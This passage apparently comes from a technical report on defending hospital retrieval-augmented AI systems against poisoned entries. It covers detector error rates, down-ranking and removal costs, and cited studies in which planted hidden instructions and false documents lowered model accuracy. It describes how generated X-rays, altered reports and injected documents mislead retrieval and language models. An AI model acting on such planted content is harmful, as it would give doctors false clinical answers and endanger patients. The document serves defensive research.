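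Explanations, such as the boxes and written reasons from MedForge-Reasoner, could make reviewers more likely to accept a wrong flag. A hospital could ask reviewers to record their own opinion before they see the detector's. It could then check how often they change their opinion and whether the change was right.

Clearances are harder to study in ordinary use, because cleared entries may never reach a reviewer. To find out what both the detector and its reviewers miss, a hospital would have to send reviewers some cleared entries along with the flagged ones, without telling them which are which.

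### Investigating instead of judging by eye

Shahriyar and colleagues check an X-ray's source record separately from its pixels, because an X-ray can look real even if the examination never took place.

A real image for comparison can help reviewers a great deal. When a reader missed a generated X-ray that was based on a real image, Wang and colleagues showed it to the same reader beside a real X-ray with the same kind of disease and asked which of the two was generated. The first results below can be calculated from the number of images each reader missed.

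| Reader's experience | Recognised alone | Recognised beside a real X-ray, after missing it alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 43% | 98% |
| 16 years | 30% | 92% |
| 13 years | 51% | 71% |
| 4 years | 12% | 69% |

The two most experienced readers did best when comparing images side by side, but four readers are too few to show that experience was the reason. The comparison also made the task easier because the readers knew that exactly one image in each pair was generated, so they would be right half the time by guessing. Overall, they were right in 82% of pairs. If they guessed whenever they couldn't tell, they recognised about 63% of the fakes they had missed earlier.

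A hospital reviewer wouldn't know that one of two images must be fake. But the reviewer may have better material for comparison, such as an earlier X-ray of the same patient, and can also check source records, the submitting site or the original paper.

| Injected entry | What to check | When the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Generated X-ray filed as a patient's scan | Whether the named site has a record of the examination | The attacker can also create records at that site |
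| Genuine X-ray with "massive" changed to "moderate" in the report | The report in the hospital's original records | The attacker changed the original too |
| Guideline with a dose changed from 5 mg to 50 mg | The publisher's own version | The published version contains the error |
| CT scan with a tumour removed on the way to the archive | The copy on the scanner, or a new scan | The scanner has deleted its copy, and the patient's condition has changed |

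A reviewer can catch the altered report or the altered dose just by comparing two documents, which takes much less medical skill than spotting the error unaided. The edited CT scan is harder to catch because the archive's copy contains the same edit.

A reviewer who read the original paper might still have missed the swapped groups in the 2018 COPD trial, because the error was in the data behind the published result. To find it, the reviewer would have needed the data or the analysis code, or at least a reason to ask the researchers for them.

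Asking the submitting hospital about an entry works only if the person who answers is independent of the attacker. The reviewer should take the phone number from the hospital's own directory, since an attacker could have put a false one in the submission. If a hospital employee planted the entry, the reviewer would also need to speak to someone else, such as the radiographer who supposedly took the X-ray.

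## Choosing between down-ranking, removal and human review

Checking an entry against its source takes time, so a hospital first needs to know how many flags to expect and how many will be correct.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a hospital's corpus of 100,000 chest X-rays contains 40 poisoned ones, all made with an image generator. The hospital screens it with either DINOv3 or the medical encoder, two classifiers tested by Shahriyar and colleagues. Both caught 93.5% of the images from an unfamiliar generator, so either would flag about 37 of the 40. The number of false flags depends on the classifier and on where the genuine X-rays come from. The table is based on five minutes of review per flagged image.

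| Classifier and genuine X-rays | False-alarm rate | Genuine X-rays flagged | Flags that are right | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, same collection as the threshold | 4.8% | 4,798 | 0.8% | 403 |
| Medical encoder, another hospital | 15.9% | 15,894 | 0.2% | 1,328 |
| DINOv3, another hospital | 59.4% | 59,376 | 0.06% | 4,951 |

One full-time reviewer would need about ten weeks to go through the flagged images at the lowest false-alarm rate, and more than two years at the highest. A reviewer who judged only by eye, and did as well as the radiologists in the study by Wang and colleagues, would reject about 17 of the 37 bad images in the first row and about 365 genuine ones.

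If the 40 entries were instead genuine X-rays with rewritten reports, DINOv3 would flag only about two of them.

A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's. Before any check, the odds that an X-ray is poisoned are 40 to 99,960, or about 1 to 2,500. A flag multiplies these odds by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate (0.935/0.048, or about 19.5). One flag therefore raises the probability of poisoning to 0.8%, two independent flags to 13%, and three to 75%. Two classifiers that examine the same pixels may well make the same mistakes, so the second flag should come from different evidence, such as a missing examination record or a conflict between the image and its report.

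### How down-ranking changes the results

Down-ranking subtracts a penalty from an entry's retrieval score:

s′ = s − λu

Here s is the entry's similarity to the query, u is its suspicion score from 0 to 1, and λ is the largest penalty an entry can get.

In a made-up case, λ is 0.1 and a poisoned X-ray has a similarity of 0.91 and a suspicion of 0.9. The penalty is λ times the suspicion, or 0.09, so the X-ray's score falls to 0.82. If four genuine entries have zero suspicion and scores of 0.88, 0.86, 0.84 and 0.83, the poisoned one drops from first place to fifth. A system that retrieves three entries no longer uses it, but a system that retrieves five still does.

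Now suppose the query concerns a rare disease and the best genuine match scores only 0.78. The poisoned X-ray still ranks first with 0.82. In general, a poisoned entry p stays ahead of a genuine entry g as long as:

s(p) − s(g) > λ(u(p) − u(g))

The similarity gap here is 0.13, so λ would have to be above 0.144 to reverse the order. Down-ranking therefore protects least when the corpus has few good alternatives.

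Raising λ also further lowers the scores of genuine entries that a detector wrongly flags. If the genuine match at 0.78 had a suspicion of 0.9, a λ of 0.15 would lower its score to 0.645, ranking it below cases of other diseases that scored 0.70.

A suitable λ also depends on the retriever. If the best matches for a typical query all score between 0.90 and 0.93, a penalty of 0.09 works almost like removal. If they score between 0.5 and 0.9, the same penalty may hardly change the order. A hospital should measure how many places a typical penalty moves an entry, and repeat the test whenever it changes the retriever. If the system has a reranker, the hospital has to apply the penalty after reranking, because the reranker calculates new scores.

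Moving a suspect document down the ranking doesn't always make it safer if the language model still receives it. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) planted hidden instructions in one of ten retrieved documents and varied its position. With ordinary RAG, Mistral-7B answered 64% of general-knowledge questions correctly without an attack, 49% with the planted document first and 12% with it last. GPT-4o-mini did better on these questions with the planted document last (64%) than first (49%). But when GPT-4o-mini wrote biographies, its score fell from 81 without an attack to 65.6 with the document first and 9.8 with it last.

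Shen and colleagues suspect that Mistral-7B gives more weight to text near the end of the prompt. They report similar trends for documents with false claims instead of hidden instructions. In the made-up case with five retrieved entries, down-ranking moves the poisoned X-ray from the beginning of the list to the end, which could make the answer worse. A hospital would need to test how position affects its own model before relying on down-ranking.

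### Comparing the expected costs

Let p be the probability that a flagged entry is poisoned, H the harm from keeping a poisoned entry and L the loss from removing a good one. The expected costs are:

keeping = pH

removal = (1 − p)L

Removing an entry does less expected harm than keeping it when p, the probability that it is poisoned, is above L/(L + H), where L is the harm of removing a good entry and H is the harm of keeping a poisoned one. For example, if keeping a poisoned entry is 100 times as harmful as removing a good one, the hospital should remove an entry once p exceeds 0.99%. A single DINOv3 flag gives a p of about 0.77%, which is slightly below that threshold.

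Down-ranking reduces how often the system retrieves the entry. If a poisoned entry keeps a share a of its retrievals and a good one keeps a share b, and harm and benefit are proportional to retrievals, the cost is:

down-ranking = p·a·H + (1 − p)(1 − b)L

If a and b are equal, this becomes:

a·pH + (1 − a)(1 − p)L

This is a weighted average of the losses from keeping and removal, so it can't be lower than both. Down-ranking therefore never beats both alternatives when a = b.

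To beat both, down-ranking has to preserve more of the good retrievals than the bad ones, and the costs of keeping and removal can't be too far apart:

(1 − b)/(1 − a) < pH / ((1 − p)L) < b/a

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, down-ranking has the lowest loss of the three options when the loss from keeping content is between 0.29 and 2.67 times the loss from removing it.

Two entries with the same suspicion get the same penalty, whether or not they are poisoned. Among such entries, b is higher than a only if the good ones are further ahead of their competitors. The detector's higher suspicion of poisoned entries is not a reason for b to be higher, because p already accounts for it.

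Down-ranking may work poorly against an attack that copies the user's question into a document, because the document's unusually high similarity to the question can offset the penalty. Suppose keeping and removing flagged documents would each cause 100 units of harm. If down-ranking leaves 90% of the harm from keeping them and causes 60% of the harm from removing them, the total is 90 + 60 = 150, which is worse than either alternative.

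M3Att's entries might be easier to down-rank. In the IU-Xray test, they reached the top five much more often than first place, so many ranked second to fifth, where a small penalty could be enough to push them out of the top five.

Human review adds the labour cost C and the reviewer's two kinds of error. If the reviewer releases a share m of the poisoned entries and rejects a share f of the good ones, the cost is:

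review = C + p·m·H + (1 − p)·f·L

The next table compares the options for an entry with one DINOv3 flag, measuring both work and losses in minutes of a reviewer's time. Losing a good entry is assumed to be as bad as spending 100 minutes. Review by eye takes 5 minutes and has the error rates of the radiologists in the study by Wang and colleagues. Checking the source takes 15 minutes, misses 10% of poisoned entries and rejects 2% of good ones. Those two percentages are invented.

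| Harm H | Keep | Remove | Down-rank, a = b = 0.5 | Down-rank, a = 0.3, b = 0.8 | Review by eye | Check the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 99 | 53 | 22 | 17 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 77 | 99 | 88 | 43 | 55 | 25 |
| 100,000 | 770 | 99 | 435 | 251 | 436 | 94 |

Keeping the entry is the best option when the possible harm is small. Checking the source is by far the best option in the middle row, where keeping and removing the entry are about equally bad and either mistake matters. In the last row, checking is only slightly better than removal. If the harm were ten times higher still, removal would be much better, because missing one poisoned entry in ten would do too much harm.

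Even when every check is worth doing, the hospital may not have the staff to do them all. Checking the sources of all 4,835 flagged images would take about 1,200 hours. It makes sense to start with the entries that the system retrieves most often, since an entry that never reaches the top-k does no direct harm. If the review queue is six months long, holding a good entry has the same effect as removing it for six months.

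### Tests of credibility-weighted retrieval

Several recent systems give less weight to documents whose source or content seems unreliable, which is similar to down-ranking them on suspicion. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this on 120 health documents, ten of which contained planted false claims. They multiplied each document's similarity score by a weight for its type of source, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work to 0.30 for AI-generated text. The weights are their own estimates.

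Multiplying a document's similarity by the weight of its source label can be much harsher than subtracting a small penalty. An AI-generated document with a similarity of 0.91 scores 0.27, below a peer-reviewed one with a similarity of 0.30, which scores 0.285. All ten poisoned documents carried one of two low-weight labels, which should also have helped to down-rank them.

Yet across ten queries, the number of top-five places held by poisoned documents fell only from 16 of 50 (32%) to 14 (28%). Four queries improved, four stayed the same and two got worse. Every query still had at least one poisoned document in its top five, so the retrieval attack success rate stayed at 100%. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%, so a hospital that measured only relevance could easily conclude that the method had worked.

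Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also point out that an attacker could label a false document as peer-reviewed. In their test, documents with false labels were harder to suppress. The weight should therefore come from a provenance record the hospital has checked, not from the file's own label.

**Weighting compared with removal.** *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared CrAM, a weighting method, with removing documents that have low credibility scores. CrAM keeps these documents in the prompt but reduces their attention weights, so they have less effect on the model's processing. Each question required facts from several general-knowledge documents, and the researchers added one false document per question.

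The table shows the percentage of Llama 3 8B's answers that were exactly right. In the "perfect" rows, the method was given the identity of the false document. In the "estimated" rows, a language model assigned the credibility scores.

| Test condition | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false document | 49.9 | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| False document, no defence | 19.3 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
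| CrAM, perfect scores | 50.8 | 20.0 | 19.8 |
| CrAM, estimated scores | 33.4 | 19.2 | 8.3 |
| Removal, estimated scores | 38.6 | 23.4 | 15.3 |

On HotpotQA, the false document removed almost all the benefit of retrieval, since the model answered 18.9% of questions correctly without any documents. CrAM fully restored accuracy there with perfect credibility scores, but recovered less than half of the loss with estimated ones.

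With estimated scores, removal beat CrAM in seven of nine combinations of model and question set, tied in one and lost in one. A false document with a low weight can still influence the answer, which may explain much of the difference. The questions were not medical, and the results would probably change if removal meant losing the only good source on a rare disease.

Jiang and colleagues also propose a system that scores single claims instead of whole documents. It ranks each claim by its similarity s and its credibility c:

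R = αs + (1 − α)c

If c runs from 0 to 1 and suspicion u is 1 − c, this gives the same ranking as s − λu with λ = (1 − α)/α. For example, α = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1, ten times the 0.1 penalty in the made-up case.

Using estimated scores, one version of this system reached 40.3% on HotpotQA, slightly above removal, and beat removal by larger margins on the other two question sets. Scoring claims separately could help with a good medical paper that has one altered sentence, because the system could drop that sentence and keep the rest. But this relies on a language model to detect the false claim, and the model may misjudge whether an unusual dose is an error.

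Shen and colleagues use weighted sampling, in which a document's rank determines how often the model receives it. Their system retrieves 50 documents and gives each one 0.9 times the weight of the document above it. It draws two documents at random according to these weights, has the model answer from that pair, and repeats this 20 times. It then looks for the largest set of answers that do not contradict each other, breaking ties in favor of answers based on higher-ranked documents.

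The top document has about a 10% chance of selection in each of the 40 draws, so it appears about four times. The 50th document has a chance of less than 0.06% per draw and appears in only about 2% of runs. Moving a flagged entry far down this list therefore gives real protection. GPT-4o-mini answered 77% of the general-knowledge questions correctly without an attack. Its accuracy fell to 69% when the top document contained hidden instructions, but was still 77% when the last document contained them. The disadvantage is that the model has to produce 20 answers for each question before the system can combine them.

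**Medical evidence grades.** Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *META-RAG*, rank PubMed articles by the strength of their evidence. Each article gets 1 to 7 points for its publication type and up to one more for being recent. A language model then assesses features such as randomisation, blinding and missing data. The system combines this reliability score r with a score T for how well the study fits the patient:

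S = r²T

For example, a study with r = 8 and T = 0.5 scores 32, while one with r = 5 and T = 1 scores 25. The more reliable study ranks higher even though its patients are less like the doctor's own.

Sun and colleagues report an accuracy gain of up to 11.4%. This matches the difference between Llama 3 8B's scores on MedQA exam questions with weighted retrieval (44.0%) and with a random selection of related articles (32.6%). The model scored 38.7% without any articles, so weighted retrieval improved on no retrieval by only 5.3 points. Part of the gain could be chance, because each retrieval score is the best of four settings and the test used 300 questions.

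When the retrieved studies conflict, the system drops an article only if it adds a lot to the disagreement and also has a low reliability score. *Med-R²* (2025) similarly filters out documents that contain conflicting facts and have lower evidence ratings. Both rules would keep a large, well-run trial that contradicts the older literature, whereas a simple majority vote would reject it. However, a planted paper that claims to report a large randomised trial could also get a high score, and so could the COPD paper with the swapped groups. Sun and colleagues did not test poisoned articles.

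**Whitelists.** The strictest form of removal is a whitelist, which excludes every source that isn't on a short list. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, gave three search models from Perplexity 130 neurology questions. The models first searched the open web, and then only the websites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Neurologists who did not know which setting they were rating judged the answers:

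| Model | Correct, open web | Correct, whitelist |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

OpenEvidence answered 82% of the questions correctly. The whitelist had an advantage because Masanneck and colleagues based the questions on the Academy's guidelines, so the two sites were very likely to contain the answers. The whitelist would do worse on questions that the sites do not cover.

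For the two stronger models, the whitelist mostly turned inaccurate answers into correct ones and hardly changed the share that was plainly wrong. Citing at least one non-professional source halved the odds of a better rating for Sonar but had no significant effect for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, the strongest model. The study did not include deliberately planted pages, which might mislead a strong model more than ordinary weak sources do.

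### A policy based on suspicion, stakes and substitutes

To make this comparison, a hospital can estimate p from the evidence against an entry, H from the clinical stakes, and L largely from the number of good substitutes.

The best choice depends heavily on whether the corpus has substitutes for the flagged entry. The middle row of the cost table covers an entry with one DINOv3 flag and a possible harm of 10,000 minutes. If the corpus has hundreds of similar X-rays, losing one good entry might waste only 5 minutes. The expected loss is then about 5 minutes for removal, 23 for checking the source and 77 for keeping the entry. Automatic removal is therefore the best choice, even though more than 99% of such flags are wrong.

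If the entry is one of very few examples of a rare disease, losing it might waste 1,000 minutes. Removing it would then waste 992 minutes and keeping it would waste 77, while checking its source would take 43. The hospital should keep the entry in use until it has checked the source.

Automatic removal works only while the database has similar entries to use in place of the removed ones. If the detector mainly flags bedside X-rays or images from one hospital's scanner, each removal leaves fewer substitutes within that group. A hospital could stop automatic removal for any group in which the share of flagged entries reaches, for example, twice the expected false-alarm rate, and recalibrate the detector for that group.

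As a starting point for judging the clinical stakes, Patil and colleagues class literature summaries as lower-risk, guideline retrieval as intermediate, and diagnosis, triage and medication dosing as higher-risk. They also warn that risk depends on what a system is allowed to do without human action. Drafting a message for a doctor to approve is safer than sending it directly to a patient, so a system that can act alone should follow the stricter rules.

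A policy based on these costs might look like this:

| Evidence against the entry | Type of question | Many good substitutes | Few good substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector flag | Lower-risk | Down-rank | Keep |
| One detector flag | Higher-risk | Exclude from these searches | Keep with a warning and check soon |
| Two independent flags | Higher-risk | Remove | Hold and check urgently |
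| Source denies the examination, or journal has retracted the paper | Any | Remove | Remove |

Down-ranking fits the first row because keeping or removing suspect content does little harm there. The hospital could apply the rules for higher-risk questions to intermediate-risk ones until it has tested its system on them.

The same corpus often serves several purposes. If the system stores a suspicion score for each entry and applies the policy when a question arrives, it can use a flagged paper in a literature summary but exclude it from an answer about dosing. Zuo and colleagues recommend tying alert thresholds to clinical risk but do not explain how. The formula L/(L + H) is one way to do this, because it lowers the removal threshold as the possible harm rises.

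A check that fails to produce a usable result is different from one that flags an image. In the test by Shahriyar and colleagues, 580 genuine NIH X-rays did not pass the quality check, but in 78 of these cases the program could not interpret the model's reply, and the researchers recorded the result as unavailable. In such cases, a hospital should repeat the check or send the image to a person, because the failure provides almost no information about the image.

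### What to tell the doctor

A warning on every answer that uses a flagged entry would soon become routine. If 4.8% of entries are falsely flagged and these are spread evenly, about 22% of answers based on five entries would include at least one falsely flagged entry. At a false-alarm rate of 59.4%, about 99% would. Doctors could easily start to ignore the warnings if so many were false.

A more selective system could run the question again without the flagged entry. If the medical content of the answer stays the same, the system only needs to mark the entry in the source list. If the recommendation changes, the doctor should see both answers and the reason for the difference. This doubles the computation for answers that use a flagged entry, so a hospital might reserve it for higher-risk questions.

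The warning should state which check the entry failed and what remains unknown. "No record confirms where this X-ray was taken" is more useful than "possibly fake" because the doctor then knows what to look for. When the system withholds the only close match for a rare disease, it should also disclose that it has left out a relevant case. Otherwise, the doctor may think that the remaining matches are the best in the corpus.

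### Appeals from wrongly flagged sources

A hospital, journal or research group whose entries are down-ranked may never notice, because the entries remain in the corpus. The hospital that runs the system therefore has to notify the source. An appeal could work as follows:

1. The notice names the entry, the check it failed and the action taken. It leaves out the exact score and threshold, which an attacker could use to adjust the next submission.
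2. The source sends evidence that the flagged file cannot provide by itself, such as the examination record, the scanner's original image or the publisher's version of a paper.
3. Someone who was not involved in the original decision confirms the evidence through an independent contact.
4. If the appeal succeeds, the hospital restores the entry and sets its suspicion to zero. It ties this decision to the file's cryptographic hash, so that an altered copy has to go through the checks again.
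5. The hospital records the false alarm under the detector and the source.

An attacker can appeal too, so the entry should keep its penalty or remain on hold until the evidence is confirmed. A deadline would prevent a hold from becoming a permanent removal.

Individual appeals are impractical when a detector works poorly on a whole hospital's images. Checking the sources of the 568 genuine Indiana X-rays that DINOv3 flagged would take 142 hours at 15 minutes each. The hospital could instead check a random sample of 30. If all 30 prove genuine, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 10% of the flagged images are not genuine. That would justify suspending the penalty for that hospital and recalibrating the detector, though it would not clear every image.

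### Rules and reporting standards

Masanneck and colleagues note that European regulators increasingly regard medical language models as medical devices, which subjects them to the EU AI Act's requirements for transparency and monitoring after release. A hospital or company that already monitors its system's answers could also track the number of confirmed bad entries, the false-alarm rate for each source and the share of appeals that succeed.

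For published studies, Patil and colleagues point to TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting framework for research on language models in medicine. Their own minimum list includes how the system failed, results for different patient groups and the form of human oversight. They also want health systems to test whether retrieved sources are current and whether citations support the answers. A corpus-screening study that followed this list would report how many genuine entries each action removed and which patients those entries represented.
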